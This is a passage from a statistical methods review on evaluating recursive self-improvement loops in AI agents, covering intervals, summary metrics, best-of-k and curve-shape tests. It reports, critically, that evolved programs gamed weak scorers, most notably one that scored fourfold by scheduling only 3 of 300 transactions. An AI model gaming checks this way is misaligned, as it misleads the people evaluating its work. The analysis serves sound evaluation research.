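| Lowest to highest run | 38 to 48 | 75% | 94% | over 99% |
| 95% t interval | 39.0 to 49.0 | 95% | 95% | 95% |

As runs accumulate, the standard deviation does not shrink towards zero, and the range tends to widen. The range is also a poor guide to the next run. A sixth run will land outside the range of the first five one time in three, and a fourth run in the ignition test would land outside its three-run band half the time.

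### Intervals for the difference between arms

Checking whether two arms' error bars overlap is a common but invalid way to test whether the arms differ. With five runs per arm and a standard deviation of 4 points, the 95% intervals separate only if the means differ by more than 9.9 points, but a t-test is significant at the 5% level once they differ by 5.8. A difference of 8 points would give a p-value of about 0.01 even though the intervals overlap. Using standard-error bars instead produces too many false positives, because the bars of two identical arms fail to overlap about 20% of the time.

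The remedy is to calculate an interval for the difference itself. Agarwal and colleagues did this for two pairs of Atari algorithms with five runs per game. Their interval for the improvement in median score was 0.01 to 0.21 from DER to DrQ, and −0.09 to 0.18 from DrQ to SPR. If runs are paired, the interval should come from the differences within pairs, as *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* advises. Separate error bars don't show how much noise the pairing removed.

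A ratio may be more informative than a difference for judging how many times better a later improver is. In the MetaRSI comparison, the later gain of 7.2 points is 1.47 times the earlier gain of 4.9 points. Suppose each gain had an independent standard error of 1 point. Edgar Fieller's method keeps every ratio $r$ for which the later gain minus $r$ times the earlier gain is not significantly different from zero. This gives an interval from 0.9 to 2.6, so the later improver could be slightly worse or more than twice as good. If the earlier gain were not clearly above zero, the interval would have no upper limit, and it would be better to report the difference between the gains.

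### Bands for whole curves and repeated checks

A shaded band around a learning curve is usually pointwise, meaning it has 95% coverage at each generation separately. The bands in Agarwal and colleagues' plots are pointwise. Over 20 generations with independent errors, at least one point on the true curve would fall outside the band 64% of the time. Successive generations of a run share a history, which lowers that figure, but it remains above 5%. A researcher who picks the generation where two arms look furthest apart therefore can't rely on the pointwise band.

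*Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests a Bonferroni correction when a study calculates many intervals. For 20 generations, each interval would need 99.75% coverage. With five runs and a standard deviation of 4 points, this widens each interval from ±5 points to ±12. With more runs, an analyst can get a narrower band by resampling complete curves, which accounts for the correlation between generations. For each resample, the analyst finds the largest gap from the original curve at any generation, measured in standard errors. The 95th percentile of these gaps sets the width of the whole band.

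Repeated checking creates the same problem over time. An experimenter who recalculates an ordinary interval after each batch, and stops once it excludes zero, will have the inflated false positive rate described earlier. A confidence sequence avoids this because it is a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true value, however long the experiment continues. The betting tests can produce one by running a separate bet against each possible value and keeping the values for which the wealth has never reached 20. With a known standard deviation, a common version tuned for 20 runs is about 1.6 times as wide as an ordinary interval at that point, so matching the ordinary interval's precision would take roughly two and a half times as many runs.

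## Which summary metric should be compared?

An experiment has several runs, and each produces a long record of scores. To compare two arms, a laboratory has to reduce each run's record to one number and then combine those numbers across runs. The method used for either step can change which arm looks better.

### Five ways to combine runs

Suppose a lab runs a loop eight times with the improver frozen and eight times with it free to change, then tests each final agent on held-out tasks.

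| Arm | Held-out scores of the eight runs (%) |
|---|---|
| Improver frozen | 38, 40, 41, 42, 42, 43, 44, 46 |
| Improver free | 36, 38, 39, 40, 40, 41, 42, 76 |

The mean is the ordinary average. The median is the middle score, or the average of the two middle scores when the number of runs is even. The interquartile mean (IQM) discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest, which here means the middle four. The probability of improvement, used earlier to compare algorithms, is here the share of the 64 pairs of runs that an arm wins, with a tie counting as half a win. A performance profile gives the share of runs above each possible score, usually as a curve.

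| Metric | Improver frozen | Improver free |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 42 | 44 |
| Median | 42 | 40 |
| IQM | 42 | 40 |
| Probability of beating a run from the other arm | 70% | 30% |
| Profile: runs above 40% | 75% | 38% |
| Profile: runs above 50% | 0% | 13% |

The free arm has the higher mean only because of one run, and the frozen arm is ahead on the median, the IQM and the probability of improvement. The frozen improver is probably the better choice for someone who can do only one run, but the free one is better for someone hoping for an agent that scores 76%. The profile shows both facts but does not give a single number to test. Eight runs are also too few to establish the 2-point lead in the mean, which has a standard error of 4.7 points.

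### How many runs each metric needs

Agarwal and colleagues compared the IQM with the median by taking two sets of runs of the algorithm SPR on 26 Atari games and raising the scores in one set by a fixed percentage. With the median, detecting a 25% improvement took about 25 runs per game, and detecting a 10% improvement took about 100. The IQM needed far fewer runs. It was also less biased, since its expected value changed by 0.006 between three and 100 runs per game, compared with 0.05 for the median.

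Those results pool many games. For a single loop, large-sample formulas give the approximate number of runs needed to estimate each metric with a standard error of 1 point.

| Distribution of scores between runs | Mean | IQM | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation of 4 points | 16 | 19 | 25 |
| The same, but one run in ten ends 30 points higher | 97 | 25 | 32 |

The mean is the most efficient of the three metrics when scores are normally distributed. When breakthroughs are possible, the interquartile mean (IQM) needs only about a quarter as many runs as the mean.

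A precise metric can still have little power, though. If breakthroughs happen only in the free arm, they raise its mean by 3 points but its IQM by only 0.6. Detecting the difference with 80% power would then take about 100 runs per arm with the mean and more than 900 with the IQM. The IQM has more power if breakthroughs are equally common in both arms and the free improver adds 3 points to every run. Detection would then take about 170 runs per arm with the mean and about 44 with the IQM.

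### The case against trimming

The IQM is therefore a good choice when extreme runs are unrelated to the effect of interest, but in a self-improvement experiment they may be that effect. If a better improver occasionally finds an edit that greatly improves the agent, the IQM discards the evidence unless this happens in more than a quarter of runs.

Trimming can also hide failures like DQN's, even across collections of environments, where Patterson and colleagues find the IQM most useful. *SUN* (2026) compares methods of exploring simulated environments. One version of its new method ranks second by IQM but fifth by median, because it collapses on some seeds of the two hardest mazes and the IQM discards those runs.

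An extremely high score can also come from an agent exploiting a flaw in the scorer. The IQM removes both exploits and breakthroughs, so the best runs still need to be inspected. A laboratory looking for rare breakthroughs would do better to check every high score for exploits, compare the means, and publish the full profile.

Papers define the IQM differently when there are very few runs. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) uses three seeds and gives the lowest and highest scores each a quarter of the weight of the middle one. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) uses the ordinary mean when there are fewer than four runs. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) averages the scores between the first and third quartiles, which can leave only the middle run. For three free runs that scored 38,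 42 and 76, these rules give IQMs of 47, 52 and 42, respectively.

### Combining tasks

Reinforcement learning researchers usually calculate the IQM from the scores of all runs on all tasks together. In the earlier example of five runs tested on four benchmarks, this would discard four of the five scores on the hardest benchmark and four of the five on the easiest, so the result would mostly describe the other two. Averaging each run's benchmark scores first and then combining the five run means avoids this problem.

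The benchmarks also need a common scale. AIDE²'s agents scored above 1,500 on ALE-Bench and below 1 on MLE-Bench, so a plain average would depend almost entirely on ALE-Bench.

### The best of k runs

Many papers on program search report the best result from several runs. This best-of-*k* score depends on the spread between runs as well as on their average. If one improver's runs have a mean of 44 and a standard deviation of 2, and another's have a mean of 42 and a standard deviation of 4, the first has the higher expected score on a single run. The second has the higher expected best score with five runs (46.7 versus 46.3), and its lead grows with forty (50.6 versus 48.3).

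Oved and colleagues examined this effect with three strategies for evolving programs, called OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve. They ran each strategy on five tasks, with 40 seeds of 200 iterations per task and the same language model throughout. They then calculated the expected best score for each combination of seed count and iteration count. The table shows how the strategies rank at 200 iterations with one seed and with forty.

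| Task | AdaEvolve | EvoX | OpenEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling for language-model servers (PRISM) | 1st → 1st | 2nd → tied 2nd | 3rd → tied 2nd |
| Planning data transfers between clouds (Cloudcast) | 1st → 2nd | 3rd → 1st | 2nd → 3rd |
| Scheduling database transactions | 1st → 1st | 2nd → 3rd | 3rd → 2nd |
| Packing circles in a square | 2nd → 2nd | 1st → 1st | 3rd → 3rd |
| Placing points to avoid small triangles (Heilbronn) | 1st → 2nd | 2nd → 1st | 3rd → 3rd |

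The most striking score came from an exploit. AdaEvolve's best program for transaction scheduling scored 21,277, more than four times the best score of either rival, by scheduling only three of the 300 transactions. The official checker accepted the program because it didn't test whether the schedule was complete. Two of AdaEvolve's forty seeds produced this exploit, so an experiment with three of these seeds, chosen at random, would have missed it 85% of the time.

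The exploit probably also explains AdaEvolve's first place with one seed. AdaEvolve averaged 4,766 over the forty seeds. If both exploits scored about 21,277, the other 38 runs averaged about 3,900, below EvoX's 4,255 and OpenEvolve's 4,229. OpenEvolve's best program also skipped about 45 transactions, so EvoX was the only strategy whose best program handled every transaction.

A follow-up, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), reran the leading programs and checked their output. AdaEvolve's best scheduling score fell from 5.06 times to 1.02 times what independent sampling achieved at the same cost. The follow-up also found another exploit at the top of EvoX's Cloudcast results, so EvoX's rise from last to first on that task may be partly spurious. The reversal on the Heilbronn problem is the most trustworthy because that problem's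 scorer validates the output, but EvoX's lead there with forty seeds is under 1%.

The ranking at forty seeds also has no measure of uncertainty. Agarwal and colleagues point out that running an algorithm $N$ times and keeping the best result is a new algorithm, and the best of $N$ runs is a single run of it. Forty seeds therefore provide one observation of best-of-40, or eight independent observations of best-of-5. Best-of-*k* is a reasonable metric for someone who will run a loop *k* times and can reliably identify the best agent, but it is a poor guide to what an improver typically achieves.

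### What to record from each run

A laboratory must also decide which number represents a run. Suppose it does two runs and measures the incumbent's held-out score every 20 proposals in each.

| Measure | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score after 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 proposals (%) | 20, 40, 44, 45, 45 | 20, 24, 30, 40, 50 |
| Final score (%) | 45 | 50 |
| Average height of the curve (%) | 40.4 | 32.3 |
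| Proposals needed to reach 40% | 20 | 60 |
| Proposals needed to reach 48% | Never reached | 80 |
| Accepted changes | 9 | 4 |

The final held-out score is the natural choice for a claim about the finished agent. However, it does not measure how quickly the run reached that score, and it depends on when the laboratory chose to stop. Run 1 would have had the higher final score if both runs had ended after 60 proposals.

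The area under a run's score curve, divided by the length of the run, is its average score. Early gains raise this average more than later ones, so a run that speeds up will have a lower average than one that slows down but ends at the same score. Averaging several measurements reduces evaluation noise, but it does not always increase power. If an improver's advantage grows steadily and early luck persists unchanged, the advantage in average score is half the advantage in final score, while the spread between runs is only 42% smaller. Detecting the difference then takes about a third more runs than with the final score.

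The number of proposals needed to reach a threshold measures speed directly, but some runs never reach it. Suppose four runs reach 40% after 20, 30, 45 and 60 proposals, and a fifth has not reached it when its budget of 80 runs out. Leaving out the fifth run gives an average of 39 proposals, which is too low. Counting it as 80 gives 47, which is still too low if the run would have needed more. The median, 45, is the same however long the fifth run would have taken. Dividing all the proposals used (235) by the number of successes (four) gives 59, which estimates the average number of proposals needed to reach the threshold if failed runs are restarted. To compare two arms, a laboratory can use the log-rank test, which includes runs that have not reached the threshold. Medical researchers use it when some patients have not recovered by the end of a study. Noise can also push a run's measured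 score over the threshold too early, so a second evaluation should confirm each crossing.

Counting proposals is an unreliable way to measure compute. In the follow-up study, Oved and colleagues found that one proposal used an average of 23,000 tokens with OpenEvolve and 34,000 with AdaEvolve. An independent sample, written from the task description alone, used 4,000 to 6,000. When they gave both approaches the same number of tokens and removed exploits, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. A later improver that reaches a threshold in half as many proposals may therefore save no tokens if it reads twice as much before each one. Sunehag's definition of recursive gain compares the work needed for a further improvement, so applying it requires a measure of total work.

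The number of accepted changes is the weakest of these measures, since even a null loop accepts some.

An agent's "score" can mean more than one thing. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 evolved agents eight times each on every task of a benchmark, measuring reliability, the average success rate, and coverage, the share of tasks the agent solved at least once. In four of the 16, evolution raised one measure and lowered the other. One agent gained 2.7 points in reliability on a set of command-line tasks but lost 3.4 points in coverage. Coverage is useful if the user can try repeatedly and recognise a correct answer. Otherwise, reliability matters more.

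### Improvement@k

All the measures so far describe the agents a loop produces. Zhang and colleagues introduced improvement@k, or imp@k, to measure the improver. An improver $M$ starts from a task agent $A$ and produces up to $k$ new agents from $A$ and its descendants, while $M$ stays fixed. Imp@k is the test score of the new agent that does best on validation tasks, minus $A$'s test score. In the earlier notation, its expected value is $g(A, M)$ with a budget of $k$ proposals. Comparing the imp@k of two improvers that start from the same $A$ is therefore a swap test.

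The separate validation tasks prevent the winner's curse. The formula in the paper's appendix takes the highest evaluation score among the new agents. If those were test scores, the top scorer among fifty agents no better than $A$ would show an average gain of 2.25 standard deviations of the noise.

Even with proper selection, imp@k can be very noisy. When Zhang and colleagues measured imp@50 five times in each of several conditions, the values ranged from 0 to 0.56 in one condition (standard deviation 0.23) and from 0.55 to 0.66 in another (standard deviation 0.045). The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so a single fix could change the score a lot. A pilot in the less noisy condition would have badly underestimated the number of runs needed in the noisier one.

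The choice of $k$ matters as well, because two improvers can have the same imp@50 even if one was far ahead after ten proposals. Zhang and colleagues also warn that imp@k does not give extra weight to gains near the top of the scale, which makes comparisons from different starting points unreliable.

A less noisy alternative is to average the scores of all the agents an improver produces. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) does this for loops of 40 generations, scoring every descendant on the same ten tasks. In the median run, the average score was 17.0% with the Hyperagents method and 29.5% when a learned model helped predict which changes would work. Averaging avoids the winner's curse, but it undervalues an improver whose proposals are usually bad but occasionally excellent. Unless the starting agent is fixed, the average also depends on which parents the search selected.

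### Clade-level metaproductivity

A clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, use the idea to judge how promising an agent is as a starting point for further self-modification. They define its clade-level metaproductivity (CMP) as the expected performance of the best agent in its clade when the search ends:

$$\text{CMP}(a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'\in C(a)}U(a')\right]$$

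Here $C(a)$ is the final clade of agent $a$, $U$ is true performance, and the formula assumes that the search can identify the best agent. During a run, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) estimates CMP by dividing the total number of tasks that agents in the clade have passed by the total number they have attempted.

Suppose agent X solves 24 of 60 tasks and its two children solve 33 and 39, while agent Y solves 30 and its children solve 27 and 30. Y scores higher than X on its own, 50% against 40%, but X's clade, which pools X with its children, scores 53% against 48% for Y's. A search guided by individual scores would therefore favour Y, while HGM would favour X.

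To test whether an agent's score predicts how well its descendants score, the researchers ran HGM, the DGM and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) to completion. They then correlated the estimate each system uses to choose parents with the highest score among each agent's descendants. HGM's estimate includes descendants' results, so for this test they left out the agent's own results and those from the branch containing its best descendant.

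| System | Estimate | Correlation on SWE-bench | Correlation on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Agent's own score | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| DGM | Agent's own score | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| HGM | Pooled score of the clade | 0.78 | 0.63 |

An agent's own score correlated only weakly with its descendants' performance, which undermines the assumption behind DGM that a better coder is a better improver. However, noise explains part of this weakness. If agents' true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and the measurement noise is 4.3 points, a true correlation of 0.5 will appear as 0.38. HGM's advantage is also less certain than it appears in the table. The correlations give more weight to agents with more evaluations, and without the weights HGM's correlation on SWE-bench falls to 0.51. Overlapping clades also share descendants, so the agents in one tree are far from independent observations.

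*Beneath the Surface* offers a cleaner comparison because it used the same process to modify agents from four pools. The highest-scoring agent did not yield the largest average improvement in any pool. This is still weak evidence that scores are uninformative. If each pool had five agents, picking one at random from each would miss the one with the largest average improvement in all four pools 41% of the time.

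HGM's reported gains are promising but small. With 800 task evaluations per system, its best agent solved 56.7% of 60 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 53.3% for the DGM's and 50.0% for SICA's. HGM's lead over the DGM is two tasks, and the same 60 tasks guided the search. HGM also used less than half the DGM's computing time. In a larger search on the full benchmark, it produced an agent that solved 40.1% of unseen tasks from a related benchmark, up from 34.8% for the starting agent.

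Pooling three agents' results reduces evaluation noise by about 40%, but a clade is still one sample of what its ancestor might have produced. The highest score in a clade is less reliable than the pooled score because it tends to rise with the number of descendants. With noise of 4.3 points, the best of three equally good descendants will score 3.6 points too high on average, and the best of thirty will score 8.8 points too high.

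CMP is useful for guiding a search, but it cannot replace a swap test, because it does not separate the improver from the agent it started with. Later members of the clade also do much of the editing themselves. To choose agents for transfer to new tasks, Zhang and colleagues use a similar measure that averages the descendants' gains over their ancestor and gives less weight to distant descendants. Because this measure subtracts the ancestor's own score, an agent that scores low by chance will look like a better improver than it is.

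### Matching the metric to the claim

The table applies these considerations to the five claims that Chen and colleagues distinguish.

| Claim | Record from each run | Compare across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Better product | Final held-out score | Mean and full profile, or best-of-*k* if users will choose among *k* runs |
| Accumulation | Held-out score at every generation | Mean score at each generation |
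| Repeatability | Whether the gain exceeds a stated minimum | Share of runs that succeed |
| Improver gain | imp@k, or cost to a threshold, from a shared starting agent | Mean difference in imp@k, or log-rank test for cost |
| Compounding | imp@k for at least three successive improvers | Change in the mean improver gain |

Any row that uses a mean can also include the IQM, and a large gap between the two suggests that a few runs largely determine the result.

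The laboratory has to choose the metric before seeing the results because different metrics often favour different arms. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* concludes that which algorithm appears best depends on the metric, the data and the tuning budget. Agarwal and colleagues found that the median and the IQM ranked algorithms differently on the full Atari benchmark. If a laboratory tests five independent metrics at the 5% level and reports whichever is significant, its false positive rate is 23%. Metrics calculated from the same runs are correlated, which lowers this rate, but it remains above 5%.

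The plan should name one primary metric and specify the details that could change its value, including $k$, the threshold, the unit of cost and the treatment of crashed runs. In the example with eight runs per arm, suppose a ninth frozen run crashed. Scoring it as zero would lower the frozen arm's mean from 42 to 37, while excluding it would leave the mean at 42.

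## Can the shape of the improvement curve reveal acceleration?

If a loop compounds, and improvements don't become harder to find, its score should rise faster and faster. A researcher could look for this upward bend in the score curve without extra runs, using only a held-out score at each generation. A clear bend would change the forecast, but it would not show that the improver had gotten better, because the agent changes along with the improver. The bend is also hard to measure precisely, because it is a difference between gains, and each gain is already a difference between two noisy scores.

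### The same curve on three scales

Suppose an agent initially solves 20% of tasks and gains 2 percentage points in its first generation. The table shows how its curve looks if later gains stay the same, shrink or grow. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of solved to failed tasks, a scale that stretches out scores near 0% and 100%.

| Later gains | Percentage points | Logarithm of the score | Log-odds |
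|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at 2 points | Straight | Bends down | Bends down until 50%, then up |
| Shrink by 10% each time | Bends down | Bends down | Bends down |
| Grow by 10% each time | Bends up | Straight | Bends up |

The growing curve is straight on the logarithmic scale because its score grows 10% each generation. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), a proposal for measuring AI autonomy, reports curvature on both a raw and a transformed scale because raw gains shrink as scores approach a ceiling.

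The way a benchmark counts success can also change the shape of the curve. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation model in which an agent solves a task only if every required component is correct. Suppose each task requires four components, and an unchanged improver raises the share of correct components from 50% to 90% in four equal steps. The score then rises from 6% to 13%, 24%, 41% and 66%, which looks like strong acceleration.

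Short curves rarely show whether gains are shrinking, constant or growing. After four generations, the three loops in the table score 26.9%, 28.0% and 29.3%, respectively. Over those generations, the growing curve stays within 0.22 points of its best-fitting straight line. Noise of 2 points, about what the earlier SWE-bench figures imply for a test of 280 tasks, hides the bend. After nine generations, the largest departure from a straight line is 1.8 points, which is large enough to detect with a few runs.

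Much larger datasets have left similar questions open. According to *Seer* (2026), which reviews the fitting of learning curves, psychologists argued for 75 years over whether human learning follows an exponential or hyperbolic curve. *EdgeBench* (2026), a ByteDance benchmark, recorded about 38,000 hours of AI agents working on 134 long tasks. Four S-shaped formulas fitted the average curves almost equally well, with typical errors of 0.390 to 0.404 points on a 100-point scale.

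### A growth model for several runs

A mixed-effects growth model describes the average curve and the differences between runs together. If $y_{ik}$ is the held-out score of run $i$ at generation $k$, the model is

$$y_{ik} = (\alpha + a_i) + (\beta + b_i)k + (\gamma + c_i)k^2 + e_{ik}.$$

The Greek letters are the start, slope and curvature of the average run, and $a_i$, $b_i$ and $c_i$ are the amounts by which run $i$ differs from them. The last term is noise. In the average run, each gain is $2\gamma$ points larger than the one before, so acceleration means that $\gamma$ is above zero.

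When all runs have the same checkpoints, an analyst can fit a separate curve to each run and apply a t-test to the curvatures. With few runs, this is safer than fitting the full model, which requires estimating how starts, slopes and curvatures vary across runs and how they are correlated.

The average curve alone can be misleading. If ten runs each make a single jump of 20 points, each in a different generation, their average is a straight line that gains 2 points per generation. *EdgeBench* also shows plateaus and sudden jumps on single tasks but smooth averages. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) points out that averaging can also create a plateau that no individual learner went through.

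Few studies collect the data needed to fit such a model. Of the 90 self-described recursive self-improvement studies in Chen and colleagues' census, 39 evaluate successive rounds or checkpoints with scores that were not part of the development signal.

### How precisely a run shows its curvature

Suppose a run has $m$ equally spaced checkpoints, and each score has independent measurement noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The variance of the run's estimated curvature is

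$$\sigma^2 \times \frac{180}{m(m^2-1)(m^2-4)}.$$

Acceleration can be estimated by fitting a quadratic curve to the scores and taking the coefficient of the squared term. With five evenly spaced checkpoints, this estimate multiplies the scores by 2, −1, −2, −1 and 2, adds them up and divides by 14, so it compares the two ends of the curve with the middle. If each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.53 with five checkpoints and 0.087 with ten. For long curves, the variance of the estimate falls with the fifth power of the number of checkpoints.

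For the loop whose gains start at 2 points and grow by 10% per generation, the best-fitting curvature is 0.110 over five checkpoints and 0.142 over ten, because an exponential curve bends more as it rises. The number of runs needed to test one average against zero is about 7.85 times the variance divided by the squared curvature, plus roughly two because the variance is unknown. That comes to about 185 runs with five checkpoints and six with ten.

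On a 60-task test, where the noise is about 4.3 points, the figures rise to about 850 runs and 16.

This calculation assumes that all runs follow the same true curve, but luck in the search affects the gains themselves and persists in every later score. Suppose the scores are exact, but each gain varies randomly by 2 points around its expected value. The analyst can then fit a straight line to the $m-1$ gains, whose slope has the variance

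$$\sigma^2 \times \frac{12}{(m-1)\left((m-1)^2-1\right)}.$$

The slope of the expected gains is 0.22 points per generation over five checkpoints and 0.28 over ten. Detecting it takes about 130 runs with five checkpoints and nine runs with ten checkpoints. Adding measurement noise would raise both run counts.

Runs may also differ in their true curvature, because one run may find an edit that speeds up later progress while another gets stuck. Suppose true curvature has a standard deviation of 0.15 across runs, so that about one run in five is really slowing down. This adds 0.15² to the variance of each run's estimate, however many checkpoints the run has.

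| Source of variation | Runs needed, five checkpoints | Runs needed, ten checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement noise | 185 | 6 |
| Random gains | 130 | 9 |
| Measurement noise and different curvatures | 200 | 14 |
| Random gains and different curvatures | 145 | 17 |
| Different curvatures only | 16 | 11 |

The last row gives the minimum number of runs needed even with perfect measurement and no random variation in the gains. With ten checkpoints, doubling the differences in curvature would raise this minimum from 11 runs to about 37.

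### Longer runs or more runs?

Longer runs need far fewer generations in total in this example. With random gains and different curvatures, the experiment needs either 145 runs of four generations, which is 580 generations, or 17 runs of nine generations, which is 153. Scoring a short run more often is no substitute for running it longer, because it does not give the curve more time to bend.

These run counts are small compared with those for the three-improver contrast, which takes 16 times as many runs as an ordinary swap test when the growth is half the gain. But they are for a test of the whole loop, not of its improver. Comparing the curvature of a free arm with that of a frozen arm takes about twice as many runs in each arm.

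Long curves can be hard to obtain. For example, none of the three AIDE² runs reached nine generations. Checkpoints after a fixed number of proposals or tokens avoid this problem and keep the points evenly spaced when acceptances are irregular.

### What can spoil the test

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) proves that if a score cannot exceed 1, all future gains together cannot exceed the remaining room, so the gains must shrink towards zero and the curve must eventually flatten. The loop that starts at 20% and grows by 10% per generation would pass 100% in generation 17 if it kept growing at that rate. Converting scores to log-odds removes the compression caused by the ceiling, but it can't correct for the remaining tasks being harder.

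The same paper shows why interpreting a plateau requires a comparison. In 401 recent software development sessions, the amount of code changed fell steadily from one commit to the next. The same pattern appeared in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools, so it can't be attributed to a limit on AI agents. For a self-improvement loop, the frozen-improver control can provide the comparison.

Curves of the incumbent's development score are also biased, because they cannot fall. In a null loop with noise of 2 points, the incumbent's expected score rises by 1.13, 0.56, 0.37 and 0.27 points over the first four proposals. Luck alone therefore produces diminishing returns, and this pattern can hide acceleration in a loop that is improving. Scoring every generation afresh on held-out tasks removes this bias.

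In *CoEvoBench*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave language models 24 hours to improve an agent's weights and its surrounding code. Among runs that produced five or more candidates, new bests were less than half as common in the second half of the later, feedback-driven phase as in its first half. Because new bests also become rarer by chance, the researchers shuffled the order of the candidates within each run for comparison. Only candidates in the first half set new bests more often than in the shuffled runs, which supports a real slowdown.

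Their other evidence for diminishing returns is weaker. The first rise was the largest in 25 of 28 improving runs, but the first candidate came at the end of an initial development phase that could include many edits. On a plot with one point per candidate, the combined gain from those edits appears as a single jump.

Correlated scores produce false curvature, either upward or downward. Suppose an analyst fits a curve to the ten scores of one run and treats their errors as independent, although random variation in each gain carries over into later scores. If the expected gains are constant, the analyst will find significant curvature about 30% of the time. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* suggests a block bootstrap, which resamples stretches of consecutive days. That can work for a long daily record, but ten checkpoints contain only a few blocks. Calculating one curvature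 per run and comparing the runs avoids the problem.

Researchers can also make progress appear to accelerate by choosing when to stop. After its second acceptance at step 6, AIDE² took 22, 11 and 8 steps to reach the next three. Had the run ended at step 47, progress would have appeared to be speeding up, but the next two acceptances took 16 and 22 steps. Stopping early can also create a false plateau. In *Where is Physical RSI capability from?* (2026), six language models controlled robots over 17 rounds of improvement. They first reached 90% of their peak gain between rounds 7 and 17, so a ten-round experiment would have missed later progress in four of the models.

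Choosing a breakpoint after seeing the data has a similar effect. With nine gains, a researcher could compare the average gain before and after any of six breakpoints and still have at least two gains on each side. Reporting only the most impressive of the six comparisons raises the false positive rate from 5% to more than 15%.

### Choosing a model or setting a contrast

Analysts often fit several formulas and choose the one with the best score, usually on the Akaike information criterion (AIC). The score improves with a closer fit and worsens with each added parameter. If gains are constant, a curve with a bend will still score better than a straight line about 16% of the time, even with plenty of data, and half of those curves will bend upwards.

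The best-fitting formula can also change with the length of the curve. *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery* (Rovai, 2026) compared a power law, which keeps growing, with a version that levels off and one other formula on five long runs of a program that accumulates mathematical rules. The version that levels off had the best AIC in four of the five runs after 30 rounds, in one after 50, in three after 100 and in all five from 200 onwards. But when Rovai fitted the formulas to the first 100 rounds and predicted the next 400, the ordinary power law did better in every run, because the parameter for levelling off had partly fitted accidental bends in the curve.

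Predicting later scores is a harder test of a curve than fitting known ones, and some curves pass it. *EdgeBench* fitted its formula to the first 6.5 hours and predicted the average scores for the rest of the 12 hours to within 1 point. That average covered 134 tasks with three attempts each, so it was far smoother than the curve of one self-improvement run.

The choice of formula can also determine in advance whether the fitted curve accelerates or flattens. *A Vision-Based Framework for Manual Assembly Verification and Adaptive Operator Assistance* (2026) reports how people learned an assembly task over 12 cycles with different amounts of guidance. A logarithmic curve had a better AIC than a straight line, but a rising logarithmic curve always flattens, so the paper warns against reading a small slope as a plateau. Its main test, for differences in learning between the types of guidance,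 gave a p-value of 0.20. *When Robots Do the Chores* (2026), a benchmark of household tasks, translates each agent's "Improvement Rate" into an idealised power-law curve, with higher rates giving stronger acceleration. These curves illustrate the metric and are not measured trajectories, so they are not evidence that an agent sped up.

A contrast chosen before the experiment is simpler. With ten checkpoints numbered from 0 to 9, the researcher can subtract the average of the first three gains from the average of the last three:

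$$\frac{(y_9-y_6)-(y_3-y_0)}{3}.$$

Each run gives one number, and a t-test across runs shows whether late gains were larger than early ones. For the loop with 10% growth, with measurement noise this takes seven runs instead of six, and with random gains it takes ten instead of nine. The extra run is worth it because the test doesn't depend on a formula for the curve. The researcher still has to choose the scale, the checkpoints and the length of the runs in advance. Model selection can then help describe the curve, but it should not replace the test.

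### MetaRSI over five terms

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the longer published series. Their system improves a language model's training data, scaffold and weights in "terms", each with the same budget. They scored the system released after each term on sealed test tasks, which avoids the bias of incumbent curves, and averaged the results over four benchmarks and five seeds. The average score rose by 10.9 points in the first term. After that, one path kept the original improver while the other updated it between terms.

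| Term | Gain with original improver | Gain with updated improver | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.9 | 7.2 | 2.3 |
| 3 and 4 together | 4.2 | 6.7 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

Tan and colleagues write that "compounding is the headline", but they also state that gains decay on both paths. The slowdown is convincing. If each term's gain varied by 2 points between seeds, the fall from 7.2 to 1.4 points would be 4.6 standard errors. The slowdown also appears in the log-odds of the average score, so it isn't just an effect of the percentage scale. On that measure, the updated path gained 0.44 in the first term, 0.29 in the second and 0.06 in the fifth.

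The updated path's total lead grew every term and reached 5.5 points, but the amount it grew by each term shrank from 2.3 points to 0.7. The updated path's gain per term appears to have risen from about 1.5 times the original improver's gain to twice as much. But with the same assumed spread, the final difference of 0.7 points has a standard error of 1.3, so five seeds are too few to show whether the relative advantage grew.

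The timing of the plateau is just as uncertain. Tan and colleagues place it at the term when a path stops gaining more than 1.5 points. This is term 4 with the original improver and term 5 with the updated one. The updated path gained 1.4 points in term 5, so a threshold of 1.3 would have put its plateau after the experiment ended.

Tan and colleagues also ran three terms with six frontier models, changing only the scaffold. The average score on a set of command-line tasks rose from 80.0% to 91.3%, with gains of 7.3, 2.8 and 1.2 points. The loop also removed a smaller share of the remaining failures each term (37%, 22% and 12%), so the gains shrank not only because there were fewer failures left to fix. But those failures may have been harder to fix, so the slowdown does not show that the improvers had stopped getting better. They compared improvers from the same starting system only in term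 2 of the earlier experiment.

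## What do the published experiments establish?

Most published self-improvement experiments test the agent that a loop produced, and far fewer rerun the loop or compare its improvers. Chen and colleagues counted both kinds in an October 2026 census. They searched titles and abstracts on the preprint server arXiv for "recursive self-improvement" and close variants. Of the 173 papers they found, 114 ran an improvement loop and evaluated it, and 90 of those describe their own system as recursive self-improvement.

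| Evidence in the paper | Share of the 90 studies |
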